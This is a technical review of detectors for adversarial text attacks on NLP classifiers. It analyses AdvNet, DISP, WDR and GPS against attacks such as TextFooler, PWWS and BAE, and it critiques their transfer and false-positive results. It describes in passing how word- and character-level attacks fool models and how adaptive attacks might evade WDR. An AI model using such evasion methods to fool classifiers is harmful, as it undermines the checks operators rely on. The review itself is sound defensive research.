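Some attacks leave simple clues, such as rare words and bad grammar. On AG News, Hauser and colleagues found that the words TextFooler removed appeared a median of 736 times in the training set, while the words it inserted appeared a median of 18 times. For PWWS the median fell from 889 to 24, but for BERT-Attack it fell only from 585 to 344. Morris and colleagues ran a grammar checker on 3,115 adversarial examples and found 294 cases of "a" or "an" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", compared with 20 in the originals.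 A detector trained on such examples could do well by learning to spot these clues. Untrained people can also spot some altered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants judged 60.3% of the adversarial examples to be computer-altered, along with 21.4% of the clean texts.

An overall score can hide a complete failure on careful attacks. If a share $v$ of the adversarial examples is valid, the detector's recall is

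$$R = v\,R_{\text{valid}} + (1-v)\,R_{\text{invalid}}.$$

Hauser and colleagues estimate that 4% of TextFooler's adversarial examples keep their original meaning. A detector that caught none of these, but 95% of the examples whose meaning changed, would still have a recall of 91.2%.

Better attacked sentences are a serious problem for detectors that rely on odd wording, but not necessarily for others. In the 2022 benchmark, for example, RDE did at least as well on TF-adjusted as on TextFooler when the target was BERT on AG News.

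Invalid examples can also make a detector look worse than it is. "The acting is enthusiastic" is an ordinary sentence, and there is no reason for BERT to represent it differently from any other positive review. A detector like RDE, which looks for a mismatch between a text's vector and its predicted label, would probably not flag it, and the benchmark would count that as a miss. This may be one reason for RDE's low recall on the short sentences of SST-2, since changing one word can more easily reverse the meaning of a short sentence.

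### Whether the meaning matters to a detector

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that invalid or unnatural texts pose little threat in systems where people read them. An attack fails if it makes hate speech no longer read as hateful or leaves a phishing email in garbled English.

Defenders of these datasets can argue that an altered text is worth flagging even if its meaning has changed. Asthana and colleagues built TCAB to identify attacks, and a clumsy sentence can still show that an account is running attack software. A company that tallies reviews automatically, with no human reader, will get a wrong total from nonsense as easily as from a good paraphrase. Even human readers don't always care about quality. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download an illegally shared document and want it even though they know someone has altered it.

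The reply is convincing for clumsy text but weaker for fluent text whose label has changed. A detector that flagged "the acting is enthusiastic" on its wording alone would also flag honest reviewers who wrote the same thing. The reply also doesn't justify using a score that comes mostly from garbled sentences to predict performance against a careful attacker. That prediction requires separate results for test examples that people have checked. Asthana and colleagues say that a human-verified version of TCAB would be useful but much more expensive. Their study cost roughly $3,200, or about 57 cents per text. At that rate, checking all 1.5 million attacks would cost around $860,000, but checking 10,000 for a test set would cost less than $6,000.

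## AdvNet, a detector tested on attack types left out of its training

TCAB's held-out test left only one attack at a time out of the detectors' training. In *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection*, Biju, Sriram and colleagues (2022) left out a quarter, half or three quarters of the attack types. Their detector, AdvNet, became much less accurate, but it did about as well on the omitted types as on the whole test set. They concluded that AdvNet transfers well to new attacks and that it lost accuracy mainly because it had fewer training examples, though their own results on training-set size make that explanation doubtful.

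### A small dataset with eleven attack types

Biju and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model for each of ten tasks. In four (AG News, SST-2, Yelp and IMDB), the model classifies a single text. In the other six, it compares two texts, for example to decide whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP) or whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI).

Biju and colleagues attacked each model with eleven attack types from TextAttack and kept the altered texts that fooled it. The clean texts are test texts that the model labelled correctly. An earlier version of the work, *Sample-specific Attention Masks for Model Transparency and Adversarial Detection* (Biju, 2021), used equal numbers of clean and adversarial texts, so guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the 2022 paper probably did the same. Biju and colleagues used 70% of the texts for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They don't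 mention keeping all versions of a source text in the same set, which TCAB does to prevent leakage.

Seven of the attack types change words. Five of these delete a word, change the word order, or replace a word with an antonym, a synonym or a neighbour in a word-vector space. The other two are the complete PWWS and TextFooler attacks. The remaining four types substitute, delete, insert or swap letters.

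The eleven attack types are less varied than they sound. The four types that edit letters are the ones DeepWordBug combines, so TCAB would have counted them as one attack. The synonym type overlaps with PWWS, and the word-vector type uses the same kind of vectors as TextFooler. The antonym type is a problem because it can reverse the correct label, as in the published example, which changes "charming" to "repulsive" in a sentence from a film review.

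The paper and the project's web page, *BERT Paths* by Sriram, Biju and colleagues, both give a total of 5,686 adversarial examples. The average for each combination of task and attack type is

$$\frac{5686}{10 \times 11} \approx 52.$$

(The paper's counts for the ten tasks add up to 6,243, which would make the average 57.) The test set holds 20% of the texts, or about ten examples for each combination of attack and task. A detector that catches 80% of an attack's examples on average would catch between six and ten out of ten in about 97% of such tests. A score for one attack on one task is therefore almost useless for comparing attacks. In Biju's earlier version, accuracy on one of the sentence-pair tasks was 100% for six attack types and 67% for two others, possibly because the detector caught two examples out of three.

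Results for a whole task are more reliable. AG News has 829 adversarial examples, so its test set should contain about 330 texts, half of them clean. At an accuracy of around 92%, the margin of error is about three percentage points.

### How AdvNet works

AdvNet uses evidence from BERT's attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. For every word, a head computes how much information to take from each of the other words, and the layer combines the results from its 12 heads. Earlier researchers had found that many heads can be switched off with little loss of accuracy. Biju and colleagues reasoned that BERT may need different heads for an adversarial example than for a clean text, even when it predicts the same label for both.

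The method begins by finding a small set of heads that is enough to produce BERT's prediction for one particular text. It multiplies the output of head $i$ in layer $j$ by a gate $g_{ji}$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{Layer}_j = \mathrm{concat}_i\,[\,g_{ji}\cdot\mathrm{Head}_{ji}\,]\,W^O_j.$$

Each gate depends on an adjustable number $p_{ji}$ through a steep curve,

$$g_{ji} = \frac{p_{ji}^{6}}{p_{ji}^{6}+(1-p_{ji})^{6}}.$$

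All gates start at 0.5. The method keeps BERT's parameters fixed and adjusts the gates over ten rounds to make the predicted label more probable. Because the curve is steep, raising $p_{ji}$ from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the gate to 0.77. After the tenth round, the method keeps the heads whose gates are at least 80% of the highest gate and switches off the rest. If the remaining heads no longer produce BERT's prediction, it lowers the 80% threshold in steps. For most texts, 20 to 40 of the 144 heads are enough.

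For the altered Yahoo item, the method would look for attention heads that can produce BERT's wrong answer, Science/Technology, on their own. The 144 values of $p_{ji}$ become the first features.

The next step is to flip the heads in the four middle layers, switching the active ones off and the inactive ones on. Biju and colleagues expected this to disturb adversarial examples more than clean texts, because they assumed that adversarial examples depend on a particular combination of parameters to fool the model. On AG News, flipping changed the prediction for 22.8% of adversarial examples and 6.6% of clean texts, but on QQP the figures were only 1.3% and 3.2%. The figures for SNLI, 96.0% and 2.8%, are probably wrong. If they were right, a detector could be about 97% accurate from this evidence alone, but AdvNet's accuracy with only the features from this step was 57.9%. AdvNet receives four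 features from this step: BERT's original prediction, the new prediction, its confidence, and whether the two predictions agree.

The last features come from predictions made partway through BERT. Biju and colleagues attached a small classifier to each of the first 11 layers and trained them without changing BERT. They ran each text through the flipped network and recorded the 11 predictions, how many matched BERT's original answer, and how often the prediction changed from one layer to the next. On AG News, the prediction changed more than once for 17.0% of adversarial examples and 3.2% of clean texts.

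This gives 144 + 4 + 13 = 161 numbers per text. AdvNet is a small neural network with two convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring numbers, followed by two ordinary layers and an output for "clean" or "adversarial". It never receives the words of the text. The gates carry most of the useful information. With only the gates, AdvNet was 83.1% accurate on AG News, compared with 76.4% with only the flipping features and 57.1% with only the layer-by-layer features.

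Because adversarial examples are slow to generate, the researchers created extra training data with CutMix, a technique from image recognition. CutMix joins pieces of several texts' feature lists into a new list. If 100 of the new list's 161 numbers come from adversarial examples and 61 from clean texts, the list is labeled 62% adversarial. The paper's table implies that CutMix raised accuracy on AG News by 8.7 points, from 83.1% to 91.8%. However, Biju's earlier version gives the same figures with the column headings swapped, so they apply to different tasks. If the earlier headings are right, CutMix added only 1.3 points on AG News.

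AdvNet is slow because it has to optimise the gates again for every incoming text. It also needs full access to the target classifier, and anyone who replaces that classifier has to compute new features and train the detector again.

### DISP and the other baselines

Biju and colleagues compared AdvNet with several methods, including DISP, an early detector trained on artificial alterations. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, designed DISP to find and repair altered words. A BERT model with a logistic regression on top classifies each word or word fragment as altered or unaltered. A second BERT model then estimates the original word's vector from two neighbours on each side, and DISP inserts the word whose vector is closest to that estimate.

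DISP's training examples are easy to produce because they don't have to fool a classifier. Zhou and colleagues altered texts at random in five ways: inserting, deleting or swapping letters, replacing a word with a random one, and replacing it with one of its ten nearest neighbours in a word-vector space. They drew new examples in every round of training, so DISP had plenty of data, but the data covered only these five kinds of alteration.

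AdvNet learned to find some kinds of altered words much better than others. On SST-2, its F1 was about 0.9 for each letter edit, 0.73 for random words and 0.51 for near neighbours. On IMDB, its F1 for near neighbours was only 0.20. AdvNet was trained on near neighbours, so the low scores can't be due to an unfamiliar attack, and more examples of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

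Zhou and colleagues also tested transfer to a new source dataset. When DISP repaired attacked SST-2 sentences, the target classifier labelled 80.8% of them correctly, compared with 63.5% without repair. With a version of DISP trained on IMDB reviews, the classifier labelled 80.1% correctly. This is good transfer, but both datasets contain film reviews and the kinds of alteration were the same.

DISP did less well against complete attacks. In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) tested it on AG News with BERT as the target, using PWWS, TextFooler and three other word-level attacks. Its average F1 was 0.79, compared with 0.87 for FGWS, which replaces rare words with common synonyms. Their own method, which takes a vote over 25 copies of the text with words replaced by random synonyms, reached 0.92.

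Biju and colleagues turned DISP into a detector of whole texts by flagging a text if DISP marked at least one word as altered. The table gives their results on AG News.

| Method | Accuracy on AG News |
|---|---|
| Random synonym substitution | 65.62% |
| DISP | 66.38% |
| FGWS | 70.41% |
| FreeLB | 75.55% |
| AdvNet | 91.78% |

AdvNet was trained on examples of all eleven attack types, so its score of 91.78% measures how well it recognises familiar attacks. FGWS had no such training, and it is of little use when an attack deletes a word or changes the word order. FreeLB is a way of training the target classifier to be harder to fool, not a detector, so its score is not directly comparable with the other two.

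The earlier version gives further reason to doubt the comparison. There, FGWS was 89.2% accurate on Yelp and beat AdvNet, which scored 87.7%. In the 2022 paper, AdvNet still scores 87.7% on Yelp, but FGWS scores 78.4%. Between the two versions, PWWS and TextFooler replaced two attacks that use language models, which should have helped FGWS if anything. AdvNet's accuracy is identical to two decimal places for seven of the eight tasks that appear in both versions, even though the attacks changed and most of the datasets grew, so those results were probably carried over. The exception is AG News, where the number of adversarial examples rose from 622 to 829 and AdvNet's accuracy rose from 86.25% to 91.78%, so this result is more likely to describe the published dataset.

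### Accuracy with attack types held out

For the transfer experiment, Biju and colleagues trained AdvNet on 25, 50 or 75% of the attack types and measured its accuracy on the unseen types and on the complete test set. The table adds results for SST-2 and for SNLI, which has the most adversarial examples of any task. The bottom row shows results from the ordinary test, where AdvNet was trained on every attack type.

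| Attack types in training | AG News: new types | AG News: all types | SST-2: new types | SST-2: all types | SNLI: new types | SNLI: all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 63.7% | 62.1% | 57.8% | 58.9% | 57.9% | 57.6% |
| 50% | 71.4% | 69.9% | 69.9% | 68.4% | 67.2% | 66.6% |
| 75% | 83.6% | 78.4% | 82.7% | 80.7% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| 100% | – | 91.8% | – | 90.7% | – | 82.5% |

When trained on a quarter of the attack types, AdvNet was not much better than guessing, with an accuracy of 60.7% on the complete test set, averaged over all ten tasks. Each additional quarter raised this average by seven to eight points, to 68.5%, 76.3% and 83.3%.

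Biju and colleagues write that AdvNet, when trained on 75% of the attack types, beats existing methods on new attacks for most datasets. Their tables show it ahead of the best baseline on five of the ten datasets, or six if FreeLB is excluded. The comparison is also inexact, because the baselines' scores come from the full set of attacks.

The paper doesn't say which types were held out, or whether the researchers repeated the experiment with other choices. Since 75% of eleven isn't a whole number, the detector presumably trained on eight types, with three held out. At least one of the four letter edits must then have stayed in training. An attack that deletes letters is not very new to a detector trained on letter insertions. The same would apply to PWWS if the detector had trained on synonym swaps.

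Later studies of attacks on chatbots and AI agents found that detectors performed much worse in similar tests. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a text that a language model will process. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a detector that was 100% accurate on a random split of the data, but only 75.5% accurate when the researchers withheld three attack types from training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, held out whole datasets of malicious prompts instead. Ordinary cross-validation gave AUCs 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than this stricter test. AdvNet's 91.8% also comes from a random split.

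### Fewer examples or fewer kinds of attack?

Leaving attack types out of training also makes the training set smaller. Biju and colleagues attribute most of AdvNet's loss of accuracy to this reduction, because AdvNet scored about the same on the left-out types as on all types.

This is a reasonable argument up to a point. If AdvNet had only learned to recognise particular attacks, it should have done better on the ones in its training. The published figures allow a rough check. If a share $u$ of the test attacks is new, then

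$$A_{\text{all}} = u\,A_{\text{new}} + (1-u)\,A_{\text{familiar}}.$$

On AG News, with 75% of the attack types in training, $u$ is about 0.25, so the accuracy on familiar types is (78.4 − 0.25 × 83.6)/0.75, or about 77%. The same calculation gives 68% with half the types in training and 57% with a quarter. All three figures are lower than the corresponding accuracies on new types. These differences could be chance, since a test on three new types has only about 90 texts, which gives a margin of error of eight points. But over all ten tasks, the averages for new types and all types never differ by more than a point, so AdvNet gained no visible advantage from having trained on an attack.

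That rules out one kind of poor transfer, but it doesn't show that the number of examples was the cause. Biju and colleagues also trained AdvNet on smaller shares of the training set. With 40% of the examples, it still beat the best existing methods on most tasks. They conclude that its performance doesn't drop much when the training set shrinks. They seem to make the same point in an earlier version of the paper, although a missing "not" reverses the meaning of the sentence about larger training sets. If AdvNet still performs well without 60% of its examples, losing a quarter of them shouldn't lower its score on AG News by 13 points.

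The conflict is clearer at similar training sizes. On AG News, 40% of the training set contains about 230 adversarial examples, while half of the attack types would supply about 290. The detector trained on half of the types therefore had more examples, yet it beat the best baseline on the complete test set for only two of the ten tasks. The likely reason is that its examples were less varied. A random 40% of the examples would include all eleven types, though the paper doesn't say how the researchers chose the 40%.

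AdvNet has about 50 training examples of each attack type, so it may need to train on many types to learn what adversarial examples have in common. That knowledge would help it detect both familiar and new types, which would explain why its scores on the two rise together.

The low accuracy may also be due to a change in the balance of the training data. If the researchers removed attack types but kept all the clean texts, a detector trained on a quarter of the types would have had about four clean texts for every adversarial example. A detector trained on such data tends to label doubtful texts clean. If it passed 95% of clean texts but caught only 29% of adversarial examples, its accuracy in a balanced test would be 62%, close to the result on AG News. It could do equally badly on new and familiar attacks. The paper gives only accuracy for this experiment, not the recall and false positive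 rates that would show whether this happened.

An experiment could separate these causes by keeping the number of examples fixed while changing the number of attack types. For AG News, a researcher could reserve three types for testing and train on 104 adversarial examples: 52 from each of two types, 26 from each of four, or 13 from each of eight. The number of clean texts would stay the same. If accuracy on the reserved types rose from one training set to the next, variety would be the reason. A second series would measure the effect of quantity by keeping the same two types and increasing the number of examples. The researcher would have to repeat both series with different choices of types, because one unusually easy or hard attack could decide the result. The four attack types that edit letters should all go on the same side of the split.

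Huang, Mao and Qian (2025) did a version of this experiment for fake speech in *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*. They produced 40,000 fake recordings with each of 16 speech generators. They trained detectors on different numbers of generators and different numbers of recordings from each, repeated every condition with three random selections, and tested on ten outside datasets. A detector trained on 2,500 recordings from each of the 16 generators, 40,000 in all, performed best overall. For a fixed amount of data, using more generators helped much more than using more recordings from a few. Extra recordings helped at first, but the benefit soon levelled off.

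The speech results are only indirect evidence about AdvNet, since speech generators are not text attacks, but they suggest that the variety of training examples matters more than the number. Adding generators clearly improved accuracy at a fixed threshold. It had a less consistent effect on the error rate at the best threshold, which measures how well the scores separate real from fake. A detector trained on few kinds of attack may therefore rank texts fairly well but have its threshold between clean and adversarial in the wrong place. Measuring AdvNet's error rate at its best threshold would help show whether it has this problem. If so, a new threshold could recover some of the lost accuracy without new attack examples.

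## Word-level Differential Reaction, a detector trained on one attack and tested on three others

AdvNet did little better than guessing when Biju and colleagues trained it on a quarter of their eleven attack types. In *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, Mosca, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) trained a detector on a single attack, PWWS, and it caught about 94 to 97% of the AG News examples from three other attacks. The detector's input is Word-level Differential Reaction (WDR), which measures how the target classifier's output changes when a word is removed, rather than the words themselves. The detector raised many more false alarms in the tests on two of the three new attacks, probably because of the choice of clean texts rather than the attacks.

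### Measuring the classifier's reaction

WDR works with logits, the raw class scores that a classifier computes before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Let $y^*$ be the label that the classifier predicts for the whole text. WDR replaces the $i$-th word with the unknown-word token, a placeholder for words outside the classifier's vocabulary, and runs the classifier again. With $\ell_{i,y}$ for the new logit of class $y$, the word's score is

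$$\mathrm{WDR}_i = \ell_{i,y^*} - \max_{y\neq y^*} \ell_{i,y}.$$

This is the logit of the originally predicted class minus the highest logit among the other classes, both computed without the word. The prediction stays the same if the score is positive and changes if it is negative. The score always compares two classes, so a news classifier with four topics produces the same kind of score as a classifier of film reviews. The difference between the two logits also equals $\log(p_a/p_b)$, the logarithm of the ratio of the two classes' probabilities, so a defender who sees only the probabilities can still compute WDR.

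Mosca and colleagues give the example of a film review that begins "This is absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen". DistilBERT correctly labels it negative. The attack changes "worst" to "tough" and, in the next sentence, a "sick joke" to a "silly joke". DistilBERT then labels the review positive with a lead of 4.02, or a probability of about 98%. The table shows the predicted label's lead when one word is removed.

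| Word removed | Original review, predicted negative | Altered review, predicted positive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| "realized" | 6.89 | 2.43 |

Without "tough", the logit is −1.50 for positive and 2.14 for negative, so the score is −1.50 − 2.14 = −3.64 and the classifier goes back to the correct label. Removing "silly" has the same effect, so the attack works only with both replacements. In the original review, even removing "worst" doesn't change the label.

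In the second row, removing "worst" from one review and "tough" from the other leaves quoted passages that differ only in "sick" and "silly", and DistilBERT favours the negative label by similar amounts, 3.43 and 3.64. WDR's signal comes from comparing each result with the prediction for the full text, which is the only reason the scores have opposite signs. The altered review is also less stable in general. Removing "absolutely", which the attack didn't change, reduces the lead of its predicted label by 3.23, compared with 0.03 for the original.

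An attack can replace words anywhere in a text. Mosca and colleagues explain in their conference slides that they therefore sort the scores from lowest to highest, which puts the suspicious ones first. They pad the list with zeros to a fixed length and pass it to XGBoost, which builds boosted decision trees. The final detector has 29 trees, each at most three decisions deep. The choice of program made little difference on PWWS examples from IMDB, where six kinds of detector had F1 scores between 90.4 and 92.4 (out of 100).

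Mosca and colleagues also used SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction, to see what the trees had learned. The first three scores in the list had the most influence, and negative values pushed the prediction towards "adversarial".

### Results without retraining

Mosca and colleagues trained the detector on 2,400 texts from running PWWS against DistilBERT on AG News, half adversarial and half clean. They then tested it, without retraining, on thirteen other combinations of source dataset, target classifier and attack. They did the same with a second detector, trained on 3,000 IMDB texts that also came from PWWS attacks on DistilBERT. Most test sets had 500 texts, also half adversarial and half clean, and the scores are averages over 30 random splits of the training data.

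The table gives most of the results. The target is DistilBERT except where the table names BERT.

| Test texts | Attack | AG News detector: F1 | Recall | IMDB detector: F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | PWWS | 93.6 | 94.8% | 93.1 | 96.1% |
| AG News (BERT) | PWWS | 92.5 | 93.0% | – | – |
| AG News | TextFooler | 95.7 | 97.3% | – | – |
| AG News | IGA | 86.7 | 93.6% | – | – |
| AG News | BAE | 86.4 | 94.5% | 81.0 | 95.4% |
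| IMDB | PWWS | 91.4 | 93.0% | 92.1 | 94.2% |
| IMDB | BAE | 88.1 | 97.0% | 88.0 | 96.3% |
| Yelp (BERT) | PWWS | 86.2 | 77.2% | 89.4 | 85.3% |
| Yelp (BERT) | TextFooler | 95.4 | 94.7% | 95.9 | 97.5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 75.8 | 78.5% | 74.1 | 85.1% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | IGA | 73.7 | 85.4% | 70.4 | 90.2% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BAE | 71.0 | 75.2% | 68.5 | 82.2% |

Changing the target classifier had little effect on the AG News detector. Its F1 fell by about one point with BERT and 2.5 points with a convolutional network, and rose slightly with an LSTM. The IMDB detector did as well with BERT as with DistilBERT, but its F1 fell by about eight points with both the convolutional network and the LSTM. One possible reason is that a decision tree learns fixed cut-off values, and another network's logits may be larger or smaller overall.

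Changing the source dataset also did little harm if the new texts were long enough. On PWWS examples, the AG News detector lost 2.2 points when tested on IMDB, and the IMDB detector gained one point when tested on AG News, although IMDB's film reviews are several times as long as AG News's short news items. Across the thirteen unfamiliar settings, F1 averaged 86.8 for the AG News detector and 84.9 for the IMDB detector.

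Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of film-review snippets of about 21 words each, lowers both averages. Mosca and colleagues explain that the classification of a clean text this short may depend on one or two words, just as that of an attacked text depends on its replacements. "Worst" was dispensable in the long review because other words supported the same judgement, which may not be true in a single sentence.

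A later experiment suggests that poor transfer doesn't explain the low scores on Rotten Tomatoes. In *RedHerring Attack*, a study of how attackers can discredit detectors, Rusert (2025) trained a separate WDR detector for each source dataset and tested it on PWWS examples from the same dataset. The Rotten Tomatoes detectors were only 55.5 to 77.1% accurate, depending on the target classifier, in a test where guessing gives 50%. Training on the right texts didn't solve the problem, and WDR scores contain less information when texts are short.

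### Misses and false alarms

On AG News, the detector's F1 is 7.2 points lower for BAE than for PWWS, but its recall is almost the same (94.5% and 94.8%). The lower F1 must therefore come from clean texts that the detector wrongly flags. The number of false alarms these scores imply depends on whether the paper computes F1 for the adversarial class alone or averages it over both classes.

Mosca and colleagues call their measure the "average F1-score", and one of their experiments confirms the second reading. When they lowered the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 on IMDB, it caught 98.4% of the adversarial examples and let through 82.3% of the clean texts. The F1 for each class and the average of the two are then

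$$\frac{2(0.984)}{1+0.984+0.177}=0.911,\qquad \frac{2(0.823)}{1+0.823+0.016}=0.895,\qquad \frac{0.911+0.895}{2}=0.903.$$

The paper reports 90.3, so it averages over the two classes. In a balanced test, this average $\bar F_1$ is nearly equal to the accuracy, $(R+1-F)/2$, where $R$ is the recall and $F$ the false positive rate. Rearranging gives

$$F \approx 1 + R - 2\bar F_1.$$

For BAE on AG News, this is 1 + 0.945 − 2(0.864), or about 22%. The same calculation gives 20% for IGA, 8% for PWWS and 6% for TextFooler. These estimates are approximate because the published figures are averages over many runs. The gap between BAE and PWWS would remain if the F1 scores covered only the adversarial class, with rates of 24% and 8%.

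This gap is strange because all four tests use the same source dataset, target classifier and training data, and a clean text contains no trace of any attack. If the clean halves of the test sets were random samples of AG News, their false positive rates should be about equal. With 250 clean texts, chance could move a rate of 8% by three or four points, but not to 22%.

The clean halves probably differ because of how Mosca and colleagues built their data. They describe generating one adversarial example from each original text, which gives a balanced set. On AG News in the 2022 benchmark, TextFooler succeeded most often, PWWS less often, and BAE only about one time in seven. If Mosca and colleagues kept only successful attacks, the clean half of each test set contains only the texts whose labels that attack could change. TextFooler's clean half would then be close to a cross-section of AG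 News, while BAE's would contain only the texts whose labels were easiest to change. Removing a word from such a text may sharply shrink the classifier's lead even without an attack, and the detector would then wrongly flag the text as adversarial.

This explanation is an inference, since the paper doesn't give false positive rates for each attack, but it fits the order of the estimates, which rise from 6 to 8 to 22% as the attacks' success rates fall. IGA's success rate is less clear. Its AG News test set has only 446 texts because of a shortage of examples, which could mean that the attack rarely succeeded or that it was slow. Running the detector on one random sample of clean AG News texts would settle the question, because the same false positive rate would then apply to every attack.

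If the inference is right, the F1 of 86.4 understates how well the detector would transfer to BAE in ordinary use, where most clean texts are harder to change. But the attack software skips texts that the classifier already gets wrong, so they are missing from the clean half too, and this makes transfer look better than it would be. Such texts often lie near the boundary between two classes, and a real system has to handle them.

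Rusert's results show how large the difference may be. On unaltered AG News texts, including misclassified ones, the WDR detectors had false positive rates of 10.7% with DistilBERT as the target, 13.9% with ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) and 14.5% with RoBERTa. DistilBERT had mislabelled 5.6% of its texts, so those texts could account for up to about half of the false positives with DistilBERT as the target.

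On Rotten Tomatoes, the estimated false positive rate is 27 to 37% for the AG News detector and 36 to 47% for the IMDB detector. Rusert found 23 to 45% with detectors trained on Rotten Tomatoes itself. The IMDB detector has higher recall there than the AG News detector, but only because it flags more texts, both attacked and unattacked.

Averaging precision over the classes also hides much of the increase in false alarms from a lower threshold. Mosca and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold where a missed attack would be disastrous, especially if attacks are rare and false alarms do little harm. In their IMDB test, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.15 raised recall from 95.2 to 98.4% and reduced the reported precision only from 92.5 to 91.5%. But the share of flagged texts that were really adversarial fell from about 90 to 85%. If attackers had altered 100 of 10,000 incoming texts, the lower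 threshold would catch about three more of them and cause about 700 more false alarms.

### Why the reaction transfers better than the wording

Attack software stops as soon as the predicted label changes. The classifier still gave the correct label just before the last replacement, so removing the last replaced word will often restore that label. This is true whether the word came from WordNet, a word-vector space or BERT's own predictions. A detector that has learned to look for a few very low scores can therefore recognise examples from attacks it was not trained on.

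The wording has no such common feature. PWWS tends to insert odd words and BAE plausible ones, so a detector that has learned to spot the first kind has little to go on with the second. FGWS, which replaces rare words with common synonyms, illustrates the difference. Mosca and colleagues tuned it on PWWS examples from AG News, where its recall was 84.6%, and on BAE examples from the same source its recall was 44.0%. WDR's recall fell by 0.3 points. (The F1 scores are less suitable for this comparison, because those printed for FGWS seem to cover only the adversarial class.)

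WDR's simplicity probably helps too. If most of the evidence is in the first few numbers of a sorted list, the trees can't memorise much that is specific to PWWS. AdvNet, by comparison, learns from 161 features, most of which describe individual attention heads.

The comparison with AdvNet isn't fair, though, because WDR trained on 1,200 adversarial AG News texts, while a quarter of AdvNet's attack types would have supplied only about 145. The attacks in the WDR experiments are also more alike. All four replace whole words, and all but IGA start with the most important ones, whereas Biju and colleagues' attack types also included deleted words, changed word order and misspellings. The WDR experiments therefore mainly test whether the detector can handle new sources of replacement words.

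Mosca and colleagues claim "full transferability", which is too strong given the results on Rotten Tomatoes and the similarity of the attacks. They are more cautious in their slides, where they list character-level attacks as an open question. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) addresses that question with a different detector. Mosca and colleagues also ask in the slides whether WDR would withstand adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade it. Their paper suggests that such an attack might spread its effect over many words so that removing any one of them would not change the output much.

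### Later tests of WDR

*Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) tested WDR on 500 clean and 500 adversarial texts for each attack. On AG News with BERT as the target, its F1 was 95.9 for PWWS, 97.1 for TextFooler and above 90 for two attacks that edit letters. It was less reliable with other targets. On PWWS examples from IMDB, its accuracy was 94.6% with BERT but 80.1% with ALBERT. These scores are not direct evidence of transfer, because the researchers adjusted WDR to get its best results. A 2025 follow-up, *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, reports the same figures for WDR, so it doesn't count as a second test.

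On AG News, WDR still does best against TextFooler, as it did when trained only on PWWS. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to TextFooler's careful choice of similar words, which leaves its examples close to the decision boundary, where hiding a word easily undoes the attack. But this explanation is incomplete, because PWWS also stops once the label changes. When several candidates would change the label, TextFooler takes the one most similar to the original text. PWWS takes the synonym that most lowers the correct label's probability, which can move the text well past the boundary. The Yelp results are consistent with this, since the AG News detector missed 23% of the PWWS examples there and only 5% of the TextFooler examples.

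Zhang and colleagues' own detector, MLMD, uses the same basic idea with a different test. It hides each word in turn, has RoBERTa suggest three words for the gap, and counts how often the target classifier keeps its prediction. A threshold on this count gave an F1 of 98.5 for TextFooler and 96.1 for PWWS on AG News with BERT as the target. Training XGBoost on the classifier's probabilities instead made little difference. The signal therefore doesn't depend on the unknown-word token, and a detector needs very little training to use it.

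More recently, Zhu and colleagues tested WDR on the 2022 benchmark with the false positive rate fixed at 10%. With BERT as the target on AG News, its recall was 96.5% for TextFooler, 94.2% for PWWS, 94.1% for TF-adjusted and 91.4% for BAE. These figures are 0.7 to 4.5 points higher than those for RDE, the benchmark's own density-based detector. BAE was still the hardest of the four for WDR to detect, but only by about three points, which supports the idea that false alarms caused most of the earlier gap. This support is limited because WDR has to train on attack examples, and those used here may have included BAE.

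WDR is also slow because it runs the target classifier once for every word. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, WDR took 384 seconds to check 2,444 AG News texts, compared with 64 seconds for RDE and 9 seconds for classifying the texts without any detector. WDR therefore took about 43 times as long as classification alone, close to the 44 words in a typical AG News item. An IMDB review would take about 160 runs.

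Most of those runs may be unnecessary. For MLMD, *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* found that at least 70% of the words in a text contributed little to detection. Skipping them lowered F1 by at most 0.9 points, but identifying them in this test required running the full procedure first. The practical version uses the classifier's gradients to choose the words in advance, which requires access to its parameters. With the same shortcut, WDR would lose one of its main advantages, which is that it needs only the classifier's outputs.

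## Guided Perturbation Sensitivity, and transfer between word and character attacks

The WDR paper left character-level attacks as an open question. Bryan Tuck and Rakesh Verma tested whether their detector, Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS), transfers between word-level and character-level attacks in both directions. Its F1 fell by 0.03 or less in four of six tests, but by 0.195 when they trained it on misspellings and tested it on BERT-Attack's word replacements. They released the paper, *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, in 2025, and the AAAI conference published it in March 2026.

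### How GPS measures a text

Like WDR, GPS hides words one at a time, but it records how far the classifier's internal representation of the text moves instead of how the output changes.

That representation is an average. With $h_i$ for the last layer's vector for each word or word fragment of a text $T$, and $\Omega$ for the set of fragments, the vector for the whole text is

$$e(T) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega} h_i.$$

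GPS then ranks the words by their influence on the prediction. It takes the loss $\ell = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the predicted label, and computes its gradient with respect to each fragment's input vector $v_j$. A long gradient means that a small change to the fragment would change the loss a lot. A word's importance is the sum over its fragments $S_k$:

$$\alpha_k = \sum_{j\in S_k} \lVert \nabla_{v_j}\,\ell \rVert_2.$$

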